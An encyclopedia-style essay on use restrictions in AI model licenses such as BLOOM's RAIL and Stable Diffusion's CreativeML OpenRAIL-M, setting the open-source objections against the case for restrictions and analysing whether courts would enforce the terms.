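# Use restrictions in AI model licenses: the dispute between Responsible AI Licenses and open-source advocates

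## What the licenses say and where they came from

A use restriction in an AI model license is a term that forbids certain applications of the model, such as harassing people, giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime. Such terms became prominent in 2022, when they were applied to two models that anyone could download for free: BLOOM, a large language model from a volunteer research project called BigScience, and Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images. The people who wrote the terms call licenses that contain them Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) and consider the more generous versions "open". The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation, which maintain the standard definitions of open source and free software, hold that a license restricting use meets neither definition. Several lawyers also doubt that a court would enforce the restrictions.

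### Licenses and the freedom to run a program

Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. In the United States, an author who provides no license keeps all those rights (Pistilli, Jernite et al., 2023, *Stronger Together*). A license gives others the author's permission to do some of these things, usually on conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff et al., 2022) lists its minimum parts: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, the property being licensed, and the restrictions.

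Programmers who give their work away mostly choose from a few standard licenses. The MIT license is called permissive because it requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms, which is called copyleft. Neither license restricts what people may use the program for.

The Free Software Foundation puts this requirement first. In its *What is Free Software?*, Freedom 0 is the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". It is numbered 0 because the list already had three freedoms around 1990, and the foundation later decided that running the program was more basic than any of them and belonged in front. Any person or organization may run the program for any kind of job without telling the developer, because the user's purpose matters and not the developer's.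 Someone who passes on a copy may not impose purposes on the next user either.

The Open Source Definition has much the same effect through its ten criteria for licenses. Criterion 5 prohibits discrimination against any person or group. Criterion 6 prohibits restrictions on use "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says the main purpose of criterion 6 is to encourage companies to take part. Under the annotations, a license may remind users that export control laws bind them, but it may not turn those laws into license terms.

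Some programmers had broken the rule long before AI licenses existed. The best-known case is the license for JSON, a common data format, which adds one sentence to an otherwise permissive text: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues cite the clause as one that fails the Open Source Definition and as a warning about drafting, since most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil.

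### Downloaded weights and hosted models

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can write rules into its terms of service and close the account of a customer who breaks them. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes, for example, that OpenAI's terms barred generating material for election campaigns.

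The developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. A week after Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was that people could download the whole thing and run it at home. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory, which a good consumer graphics card could supply. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on somebody else's machine and has no account to close. BigCode, a project that released code-writing models under similar terms, says in its questions and answers on *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting it, though whoever hosts a copy can revoke a user's access key. A developer without such a key to revoke can rely only on the license,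 backed by the threat of legal action.

### From source code to model weights

The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, began with software licenses. McDuff and colleagues date the proposal to 2018, and the initiative's own timeline puts the first prototype licenses in January 2019. Its *Responsible AI Source Code License* (February 12, 2019) has a long, specific list of banned uses. Users may not, for example, infer a person's race or religion, set insurance premiums based on someone's lifestyle, or estimate from a face whether someone is a criminal. A licensor who finds a forbidden use may terminate the license, disable the software, demand the destruction of every copy and announce the violation on a website for a year.

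Contractor and colleagues, several of them members of the initiative, first circulated their general case for such licenses in 2020 and published it at a conference in June 2022. They turned existing ethical guidelines and fact sheets about models' weaknesses into contract clauses. One of their examples is a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States. Its fact sheet reports poor forecasts elsewhere, so the sample clause forbids using the model outside that region.

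BigScience was the first big test. More than a thousand volunteer researchers worked on the project between May 2021 and July 2022, according to Pistilli and colleagues, and they agreed on an ethical charter as well as a model. The BigScience RAIL License v1.0 is dated May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022), and the BLOOM model card gave July 11 as the model's expected release date. Unlike the initiative's earlier texts, the license restricts use of the weights but not the source code, and later licenses kept this distinction. The project released the code separately under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license, according to its paper *BLOOM* (2022).

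Two closely related licenses followed in August 2022. The BigScience OpenRAIL-M, dated August 18, can be used with any model, whereas the original covered only BLOOM. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from the university research group behind Stable Diffusion, is dated August 22, the day of that model's public release.

### BLOOM's license, clause by clause

Under clauses 2 and 3, each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model, plus a license to any patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. The RAIL Initiative likens these grants to those in Apache 2.0. As in that license, a user who sues anyone, alleging that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent license. BLOOM's license permits commercial use. The 2019 text expressly allowed termination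 for forbidden uses, but BLOOM's license has no such clause, so copyright and contract law determine how a breach affects the permission.

Clause 5 of BLOOM's license forbids the uses listed in Attachment A, for both the model and its derivatives. Derivatives include fine-tuned copies, which have been trained further for a particular job, and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform like BLOOM. A developer could therefore have obligations under the license without having copied any of BLOOM's weights.

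Clause 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs its use, notify recipients of the restrictions, and give them a copy of the license. Under clause 5, licensees must also require their own users to comply. Offering the model over the internet counts as distribution, so a company that offers a modified version online must pass on the restrictions even if the model stays on its own servers.

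The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to power a commercial chatbot. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, so the company may sell it under an ordinary commercial license only if that license includes the use restrictions. Customers who build on the model must also pass the restrictions on.

**Other terms for derivatives.** Beyond that, the company can do as it likes, including charging money, keeping its modifications secret and adding its own conditions. The initiative compares the flow-down to copyleft. Both require distributors to pass terms on to the next user, but the flow-down preserves restrictions rather than the freedoms that copyleft protects. As the initiative acknowledges, this means nobody can release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under a license that meets the Open Source Definition.

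Under clause 6, the licensor claims no rights in the model's output, but the user is responsible for it, and "no use of the output can contravene any provision" of the license. A person who generates harmless text and later uses it to harass someone therefore breaches the license.

**Remote control and updates.** Clause 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. The licensor has no means of exercising this right over a copy on someone else's hard disk. The clause also obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigScience meant this for cases where a new version fixes a dangerous fault, but some users read it as a duty to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model, and several later licenses dropped the requirement.

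The remaining clauses are standard in free software licenses. They disclaim warranties and liability for damages, and they keep the rest of the license in force if a court strikes out one part.

### The forbidden uses

Attachment A to BLOOM's license has 13 items. The developers' entry in an OECD catalogue of AI tools traces them to the model's technical limits and to ethical and legal concerns, the latter drawn from the BigScience charter and from the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Sorted by kind, and set beside the Stable Diffusion license, they look like this:

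| Kind of use | What BLOOM's license forbids | Stable Diffusion's license |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Any use that breaks an applicable law or regulation | Kept |
| Harmful to particular people | Exploiting or harming minors; spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone; defamation and harassment; manipulating members of a vulnerable group in ways likely to injure someone | Kept |
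| Deceptive | Falsehoods meant to harm others; machine-generated text without a disclosure; impersonation | Disclosure and impersonation items deleted |
| Unfair or fully automated treatment | Automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations; discrimination by protected characteristics; discrimination or harm based on social behavior or personality | Kept |
| Sensitive fields | Medical advice and the interpretation of medical results; information for courts, police, immigration or asylum procedures | Kept |

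The items do not all use the same test. Spreading false information is a breach only if the user does it "with the purpose of harming others". A use that "has the effect of discriminating" is a breach even if the user did not intend to discriminate. The medical item reads, in full, "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". It contains no test of harm, so taken literally it applies to a hospital with a carefully tested system as well as to a quack.

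A user in the hospital's position can ask for an exception. In the RAIL Initiative's explanatory post, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the drafters invite people whose harmless use falls under a restriction to contact the licensor, who may grant separate permission. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses in this family and found that nearly all simply ban a use, though a few add caveats.

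BLOOM's license bans impersonation outright. The general version of the license, dated August 18, bans impersonating people only "without their consent" and gives deepfakes as the example. Stable Diffusion's license, dated August 22, has no such ban, although Stable Diffusion, unlike BLOOM, could generate pictures of people. It also omits the duty to disclose that content is machine-generated. The RAIL Initiative records both deletions but gives no reason for them. CompVis also rewrote the preamble to mention artists and creative tools but otherwise followed BigScience closely, so the image generator's license includes a ban on medical advice and a clause about asylum procedures.

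### The naming scheme

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was open and whether they could redistribute it. Meta had also released models under licenses that restricted use, but those licenses allowed only research. In August 2022 the initiative responded with a naming convention in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. A license counts as a RAIL if it restricts certain uses and requires at least the same restrictions downstream. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets users relicense the model and its derivatives as they choose, as long as they keep the restrictions. *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, by Benjamin, Cambo and colleagues, describes a later tool for composing licenses, which adds "Research RAIL" for terms that allow use, modification and sharing for research but not for commerce. Plain "RAIL" then covers licenses with further conditions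 on who may use the work and how.

The suffix in a RAIL license's name shows what the license restricts: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. Licenses that restrict more than one of these list the letters in that order, so a license for a model and its source code is a RAIL-MS. BLOOM's license predates this convention and has only "RAIL" in its title, but the initiative now classifies it as the first OpenRAIL-M.

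Licenses with "Open" in their names under this scheme are not open source licenses, as the initiative itself states in capital letters in its FAQ. The name also doesn't determine which uses a license forbids, because each licensor can change the list. For example, BigCode's OpenRAIL-M for code-writing models includes a ban on generating malware, which is absent from BLOOM's license.

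## The case for restricting uses and the case for unrestricted freedom

### Release with conditions, or not at all

The case for use restrictions starts with developers who want to share a model but worry about how some people will use it. According to McDuff and colleagues, a team that lacks the resources for a custom legal agreement often has to either release its model without restrictions or not release it at all. Large companies had other options. In 2019 OpenAI published only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and it later offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. Contractor and colleagues argue that some developers don't want to hold their work back and others can't release it in stages. They consider a license with use restrictions less extreme than a partial release.

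BigScience ruled out an open source license for BLOOM because of what people might do with such a model, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis told Analytics India Magazine. Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, helped draft BLOOM's license.

The strength of this argument depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If BigScience would have kept BLOOM private, the license gave the public a model it would not have had. A developer who would otherwise have used Apache 2.0 only removes permissions by choosing a RAIL.

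The free software movement does not accept that withholding a program is worse than releasing it with restrictions. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* argues that giving people a program without the four freedoms mistreats them, whereas keeping it private "does not mistreat anyone". A developer who keeps a program private misses a chance to do good, which the essay distinguishes from doing wrong. This position is consistent, but it will appeal mainly to people who already think a restricted copy wrongs its user. Someone with a restricted copy of BLOOM can still do more than someone with no copy.

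### Why four developers chose these licenses

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers and software developers for 30 minutes each. They had 8 to 30 years of experience, and each had released a project under a responsible AI license in the previous two years. The projects included language models, code models, and software for robotics and computer vision. All four said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. One, a roboticist, wanted terms against physical destruction, which other licenses lacked.

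Some of their reasons had less to do with misuse. One interviewee said that licenses like Apache 2.0 were not written for machine learning, and another said that open source licenses did not suit datasets. The RAIL Initiative says in its FAQ that existing open source licenses cover code, not models or data. These are reasons to write a new license, but a new license could still allow any use of the model.

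The interviews also show why a ready-made license appealed to them. One entrepreneur said licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team lacked. Another interviewee had avoided modifying an open source license because users would struggle to tell the modified version from the original.

The interviews are evidence of why these four people adopted the licenses. McDuff and Contractor belong to the RAIL Initiative, and their team did not interview developers who considered such a license and chose another.

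### Who knows what a model is fit for

A developer usually knows a new model's weaknesses better than the people who download it. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that gets many words wrong. The errors hardly matter to someone translating for fun, but they could be dangerous in a medical or legal document. A legislature would struggle to write a general rule that separates the two cases, because no single error rate would work as the cutoff for every system. The developer can use the license to prohibit translating medical and legal documents with the system.

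This is a good argument for telling users about the weakness, but it isn't enough to show that the developer should forbid the use. Many developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and intended uses. McDuff and colleagues object that model cards include no means of enforcement. But a hospital that reads the card, tests the system on its own documents and corrects the errors may end up knowing more than the developer about how the system performs on those documents. The flow-down makes this more likely, because it also binds people who have retrained the model into something its original developers have never seen.

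Such a hospital could ask for an exception, but the licensor would still decide whether to grant it. According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, licensors usually base restrictions on what they know about a model's abilities and limits. Stable Diffusion's license is hard to reconcile with that account, because its ban on medical advice came from a license for a language model.

### Norms before laws

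Contractor and colleagues wanted licenses to succeed where ethical guidelines had not. They cite a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, at least 73% of which endorsed principles such as transparency and fairness, and point out that no one outside the companies enforces them. Laws bind companies but arrive late. Their example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Facebook in December 2020 over conduct that included its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A license applies from the day of release, and if enough developers forbid the same uses, they may establish a norm. Contractor and colleagues saw licenses as a complement to legislation.

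Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, argued against such clauses a decade before BLOOM. His essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that a clause against fraud adds nothing in a country where fraud is already a crime, and that a clause against torture would fail because the state enforces licenses, and a state that tortures people will ignore this one. US courts have dismissed suits by torture victims because their treatment was a national security secret, and Stallman expects the courts would dismiss a programmer's suit too.

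That leaves lawful activities on which people disagree. The animal rights group PETA, for example, proposed a license that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and would not want PETA to decide the matter for everyone who uses a program.

By Stallman's reasoning, BLOOM's ban on unlawful uses is superfluous because the law already prohibits them. Its ban on supplying information for asylum procedures goes further, since many such uses were lawful in 2022 and RAIL licenses were meant to cover conduct that legislators had not yet reached. Stallman objects to this kind of restriction because it gives developers power over what users do. He compares a developer to a pen maker, who should have no say over what people write, even if they write orders to torture a dissident. He adds that a programmer who dislikes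 some use can decline to write the features for it.

That last suggestion suits a text editor better than an AI model. Contractor and colleagues observe that much the same kind of network can find tumors in mammograms, recognize faces or pick out people in drone images, depending on the images it was trained on. A language model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, and it has no separate feature for threats that its developer could leave out.

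### Combining works under different restrictions

Contractor and colleagues see an advantage in letting each developer act on a personal view of responsible use, but Stallman expects this to cause chaos. If free operating systems accepted restricted programs, he writes, one program would prohibit use for processing meat, another would prohibit it only for pigs, and a developer who hated spinach would allow use for any other vegetable. Users would have to check the license of each program and of the hundreds of components behind it. He thinks most of them would turn to proprietary software instead.

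RAIL's proponents concede much of this. McDuff and colleagues sorted the clauses of seven licenses into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medicine or the military. A product built from several such works would most likely be subject to the stricter set of terms, and a component under the GNU General Public License (GPL) might rule out an OpenRAIL license. McDuff and colleagues propose a common menu of clauses, a license generator, and a program that scans a project's components for conflicts.

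Such tools would help people find the restrictions, but a system that combined a model barred from medicine with one barred from military work would still be barred from both uses.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be able to use an AI system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it.

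Under BLOOM's license, a hospital that wanted to use the model would need an exception from BigScience, a volunteer project that finished its work in July 2022. To use an open source system, the hospital would still have to comply with medical law, but it would not need the developer's permission.

The definition also requires developers to publish enough for others to modify the system properly:

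- **Data information.** A skilled person must be able to build a substantially equivalent system from the description of the training data. Developers may keep back data that they cannot legally share, such as patient records, but must still describe it in full. They must also list all the public data and anything that others can obtain, including for a fee.
- **Code.** This means the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under licenses that the Initiative has approved.
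- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights under terms that the Initiative has approved. Such terms may require people to release modified versions on the same terms.

The same requirements apply to someone who offers only weights. A model under Apache 2.0 with secret training data therefore does not meet them, even though its license restricts no uses.

The definition contains no safety limits. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers remain free to follow ethical principles, and that the responsible use of AI, including government regulation, is "a separate conversation". The RAIL authors' argument starts from the premise that governments act slowly, so for them this position leaves a gap in the years before regulation arrives.

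Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and three others failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM was one of a few that would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications, but they suggest that BigScience had published enough about its data and code, and that only the license kept BLOOM from passing.

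The Open Source Initiative had not softened this position by late 2026. In September, its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) welcomed open-weight models because people can run them on their own machines and train them further on their own data, but maintained that only open source AI gives users all four freedoms without restriction. Its main complaint was about missing data and code, without which users cannot fully investigate why a model gives a certain answer. In October, the Initiative held the first of its Open Source AI Salons, in Raleigh, North Carolina, to discuss the definition's impact and application. Version 1.0 of the definition was still current in November, two years after its release.

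### The Free Software Foundation's statement

The Free Software Foundation criticized the RAIL licenses in April 2026 in "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical", a statement by its licensing and compliance manager. According to the statement's summary, which the blogger wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, any license that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". This follows directly from Freedom 0, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that Freedom 0 should be absolute.

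In the statement's second argument, which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length, the foundation says that to control the machine learning they use, people need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it. RAIL licenses require none of these. A company could obey every use restriction and still keep its users dependent on it, while the word "responsible" made the product look ethical, which the foundation calls unethical marketing.

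The foundation is right that RAIL licenses allow a company to fine-tune BLOOM, keep the changes secret and sell the result. But a company could do the same with a model under the MIT license or Apache 2.0, both of which the foundation accepts as free licenses. The objection therefore applies to permissive licenses as much as to RAIL, and supports copyleft over both. It is also weaker for some releases, such as BLOOM, whose weights and code BigScience published.

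The Free Software Foundation wants developers to release their complete training data, while the Open Source Initiative accepts a description of any data the developer cannot share. A post on the Initiative's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, welcomed the stricter view, arguing that outsiders cannot collaborate on a model when most of the work went into a dataset they cannot see.

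The foundation also argues that a use restriction can stop people from using a program for the common good, as BLOOM's medical ban might. Instead of use restrictions, it recommends strong copyleft licenses, giving copyrights to organizations that can afford to enforce them, and government and community support for tools that respect users' freedom. These measures would give users more control over their software but would do little to help someone whom another user harasses with it.

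### Copyleft also imposes conditions

Some Slashdot readers replied that the foundation's own GPL imposes many conditions, so the foundation too restricts conduct it considers harmful. The RAIL Initiative's comparison between flow-down and copyleft could support the same argument.

The GPL and BLOOM's license attach their conditions to different acts. The GPL's preamble, which *What's wrong with ethical software licensing?* quotes, places responsibilities on people who distribute copies of a program or modify it. Suppose an insurer runs a GPL program on its own computers to cancel customers' policies automatically. The GPL imposes no obligations on that use, but if the insurer sells a modified version, it must offer the buyers the source code, whatever they plan to do with the program. BLOOM's license forbids the insurer to automate the cancellations with BLOOM, even if it never distributes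 the model.

The Affero GPL is a harder case because it comes close to setting a condition on running a program. Anyone who modifies a program under this license and runs it as an online service must offer the source code to the service's users. But this duty is the same regardless of who runs the service or what it is for.

A RAIL license sets conditions on sharing and on use. Its flow-down clause, which requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the use restrictions, governs sharing, much as copyleft does. The Open Source AI Definition also allows terms that carry over to modified versions. The Free Software Foundation objects to the list of forbidden uses, so it can defend the GPL's conditions on sharing without contradicting itself.

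The two sides also disagree about whom a license should protect. Copyleft limits what one person may do so that the next user has the same freedom. Use restrictions limit the user to protect people who may never touch the software, such as an asylum seeker whose file a model has summarized. Stallman thinks a software license's job is to protect users' freedom, which leaves the law to protect the asylum seeker. RAIL's creators think a license can do both, and they trusted the law least where it had not caught up with AI.

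Programmers were already arguing about use restrictions before BLOOM. The ethical source movement, whose leading figures include Coraline Ada Ehmke, writes licenses that forbid unethical uses but otherwise generally resemble open source ones. *'Ethical Source'*, part of The Turing Way handbook on research practice, describes the adoption of these licenses as relatively limited. RAIL licenses spread further because they came with models that many people wanted.

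### The word "open" and the right to restrict

Part of the dispute is over the word "open". The RAIL Initiative grants that its licenses are not open source but defends calling them "open", and says in its FAQ that its main aim is "not to evangelize what is open". McDuff and colleagues explain that some developers value the label because it signals that others can treat the work much like open source code. Defenders of the term "open source" consider this signal dangerous because a programmer who trusts it may build on the model and only later discover that the result cannot carry an open source license.

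The two sides discussed the problem in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 webinar *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*. The speakers were McDuff, Contractor, Jenny Lee of the RAIL Initiative and the open source lawyer Luis Villa. They traced the licenses to worries about the careless release of AI, prompted by events such as the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that exploited Facebook users' data. One proposal was to leave the term "open source" unchanged and call models with use restrictions "responsible source".

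The RAIL authors would lose little by adopting the new label, since they do not claim to be open source, and it would meet the objection that "open source" must keep one meaning. It would not satisfy the Free Software Foundation, which rejects the restrictions under any name and already considers the word "responsible" misleading. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Initiative's website, also treats the name as secondary. Its main questions are whether the open licensing movement should accept responsible licensing as a form of openness, and whether giving up the most permissive licenses is worth it.

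It is possible to support BigScience's restrictions on BLOOM while agreeing that the model is not open source, or to care little about that label and still think a group of volunteers should not tell a hospital what to do with a model. Which position is stronger depends largely on whether the restrictions prevent any harm, and BigScience's drafters warned that including them in the license might not be enough to stop misuse.

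## Whether the restrictions can be enforced

Suppose a lab releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. A company trains it further to write marketing messages and sells the result under its own license, which includes the use restrictions, as the flow-down clause requires. A customer then uses this version to write hundreds of abusive messages to a neighbor. This breaks the restriction against using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", but it is much less clear who can sue the customer.

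### Who can sue

The flow-down clause requires "an enforceable provision". The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) asked in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, "Enforceable by who?" The clause may mean that the company must be able to enforce the restrictions, or only that the company must write them into its license. On the second reading, the ordinary rules apply. The parties to a contract can enforce it, and the owner of a copyright can sue for infringement, but the neighbor is neither a party to the license nor the copyright owner.

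The neighbor could claim to be a third-party beneficiary, someone whom the parties to a contract meant to benefit and who can enforce it without having signed it. Mitchell compares this to a lawsuit over the GPL that was then under way. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, had bought televisions made by Vizio and argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce the duty to share source code. OpenRAIL-M leaves open whether victims of misuse have any such right.

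Under the license, the company must also "require" its users to comply. Mitchell could argue either way about whether this means warning or suing a customer who doesn't, so the lab may have no claim against the company if it ignores the neighbor's complaints.

| Who sues whom | Claim | What the claim depends on | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab sues customer | Copyright infringement | The weights have a copyright, and the ban on harassment is a condition of the permission to copy them | Damages; an order to stop using the model |
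| Lab sues company | Breach of contract | The company left out the restrictions, or had a duty to act against the customer | Damages for the lab's loss; an order to comply |
| Company sues customer | Breach of contract | The customer agreed to the terms, and copyright law does not override them | Damages for the company's loss; an order to stop |
| Neighbor sues customer under the license | Breach of contract, as a third-party beneficiary | The parties meant to give victims this right, and the contract is valid | Damages for the neighbor's loss; an order to stop |

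Winning a lawsuit over a violation might not bring in much money. Mitchell notes that the violator may have little to offer beyond a promise to stop, while lawyers expect to be paid.

### Copyright in the weights

The lab never dealt with the customer, so it has no contract with them and needs a copyright claim, which doesn't depend on the customer having agreed to anything. Kate Downing, another lawyer, identified the missing contract as a weakness of the licenses in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023). In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open source license can be conditions of the permission to copy, so a person who breaks them infringes the copyright.

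A developer can enforce use restrictions through copyright only if copyright protects the model's weights. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that it does in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They start from the rule that US copyright protects only human authorship. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register a picture that an AI system made from a written prompt. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the system determines how to carry them out. Similarly, a lab chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets each of the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

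Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. One could object that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers people can't read, and that anyone who downloads a model copies all of it. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is translated from code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

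The lab might claim copyright in the training data or the software instead of the weights. A collection of training texts can be copyrighted if someone selected them creatively, but gathering whatever is available online is not a creative selection, and a model seldom resembles the collection as a whole. AI companies would also be reluctant to argue that a model contains its training data, because the writers and artists suing them make the same argument. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can replace it, and BLOOM's license doesn't restrict the code.

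If Henderson and Lemley are right, the lab loses its main way to enforce the license. An open source license works because a violator loses permission to copy, but nobody needs permission to copy something that copyright does not cover. Their view is a prediction based on Copyright Office policy and cases about conventional software. Even if a court disagreed, the lab would face another obstacle, because US courts treat a license term as a condition of the copyright permission only if it relates to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. The duty to pass on the license clearly relates to those rights. The ban on harassment does so less clearly, because the customer did the harm by sending messages rather than by copying the model.

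### Whether anyone agreed to the terms

The company is better placed than the lab to enforce the restrictions because it sold the model to the customer directly. US courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states said that terms a user must click to accept are enforceable, terms merely posted on a website are not, and terms on a page stating that signing in means accepting them fall in between.

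Meta and Stability AI make people click to accept the license before downloading certain models from the official pages. But other people regularly upload copies with the license changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a web page offering one of Stability AI's models with no terms. A court might well decide that someone who downloaded a model from such a page had not agreed to any license terms.

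A developer seeking damages would also have to show that it lost something itself, even if other people suffered most of the harm. Henderson and Lemley expect such damages to be hard to establish. They also doubt that a developer that disclaims any rights in its model's output, as BigScience did, can sue for breach of contract over what people do with that output.

Laws against hacking are no substitute for enforceable license terms. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people do not violate the main federal hacking law merely by misusing something they are allowed to access. Anyone who has downloaded a model already has access to all of it, so Henderson and Lemley think even removing a filter for sexual images would not count as hacking.

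### When copyright law overrides the contract

A valid contract can still be unenforceable because of copyright preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. The doctrine also covers material that copyright doesn't protect, since otherwise a company could use a contract to take ownership of what Congress left free for everyone.

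Courts generally ask whether a claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the agreement itself was such an element, which protects almost every contract. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected the claim because it was an attempt to control copying.

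Under a broader test, courts ask whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, applied it in 2024 when X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that had collected and sold public posts. X did not own the posts, and Alsup concluded that its terms would set up a "private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms are more likely to survive these tests than bans on competition. Many AI companies forbid customers from using their systems' output to train rival models. Such a ban resembles Genius's claim because it controls the copying of material the company does not own, and courts may also reject it as anticompetitive. A ban on harassment instead restricts the purpose of a use and protects interests outside copyright, such as privacy and safety.

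The company's claim against its customer would therefore have a fair chance in Chicago and a less certain one in New York. If other judges adopt Alsup's approach, the claim could fail anywhere. Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce narrow, specific terms that have little to do with copying. BLOOM's ban on harassment fits that description better than the clause that extends the license to separate models trained on BLOOM's output.

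### Vague terms

Downing also objects to the wording. The harassment clause forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which a person can do by telling the truth. Read literally, the clause would bar a reporter from using the model to write a critical article about a polluter. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to scrutinize vague restrictions more closely.

Downing also raises copyright misuse, a defense against owners who use a copyright to gain control that the law does not give them. In the leading case, from 1990, a court found misuse in a software license that barred the licensee from competing for 99 years. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on harassment does not protect the lab from competitors. The defense might be stronger against a list of restrictions that also regulates medicine, policing and asylum procedures.

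Some users objected to restrictions that were clear. BigScience invited public comments on BLOOM's license in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. One commenter researched ways to hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship. BLOOM's license requires a notice that a machine wrote the text, and the method fails if the text carries that notice. The researcher feared that wide use of the clause would threaten the whole field, and BigScience promised to discuss the comment.

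### The record

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. Developers had suspended some accounts on their own services. Meta had sent takedown notices to websites hosting unauthorized copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

Stable Diffusion's licenses forbid harassment, yet people regularly modified open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and no developer sued them. The cost of a lawsuit only partly explains this, since some of the developers are very large companies. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies collected much of their own training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A company that sued to enforce its own terms might strengthen the preemption doctrine if it lost, or help those websites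 sue it if it won.

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit sought civil penalties and an injunction under California's unfair competition law. The city did not need to hold a copyright in the weights or show that the website owners had accepted a license.

A hosting platform can also enforce a restriction without going to court. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned singing model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Staff cited the custom license of one of the model's components, which prohibited political use. Someone who objects to a model could ask a platform to take it down, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy. The Xi case also shows that such a restriction can suppress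 political expression as well as abuse.

### Whether the terms survive downstream

Unlike the company in the example, many real developers seem not to pass the restrictions on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed popular models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They classed 35.5% of the links between a model and a project as license violations. In 85% of those violations, a project under a permissive license used a model whose license was written for machine learning, a type that often restricts use. Only 0.4% of the projects using such models kept a license of that type, compared with 25.3% for copyleft models.

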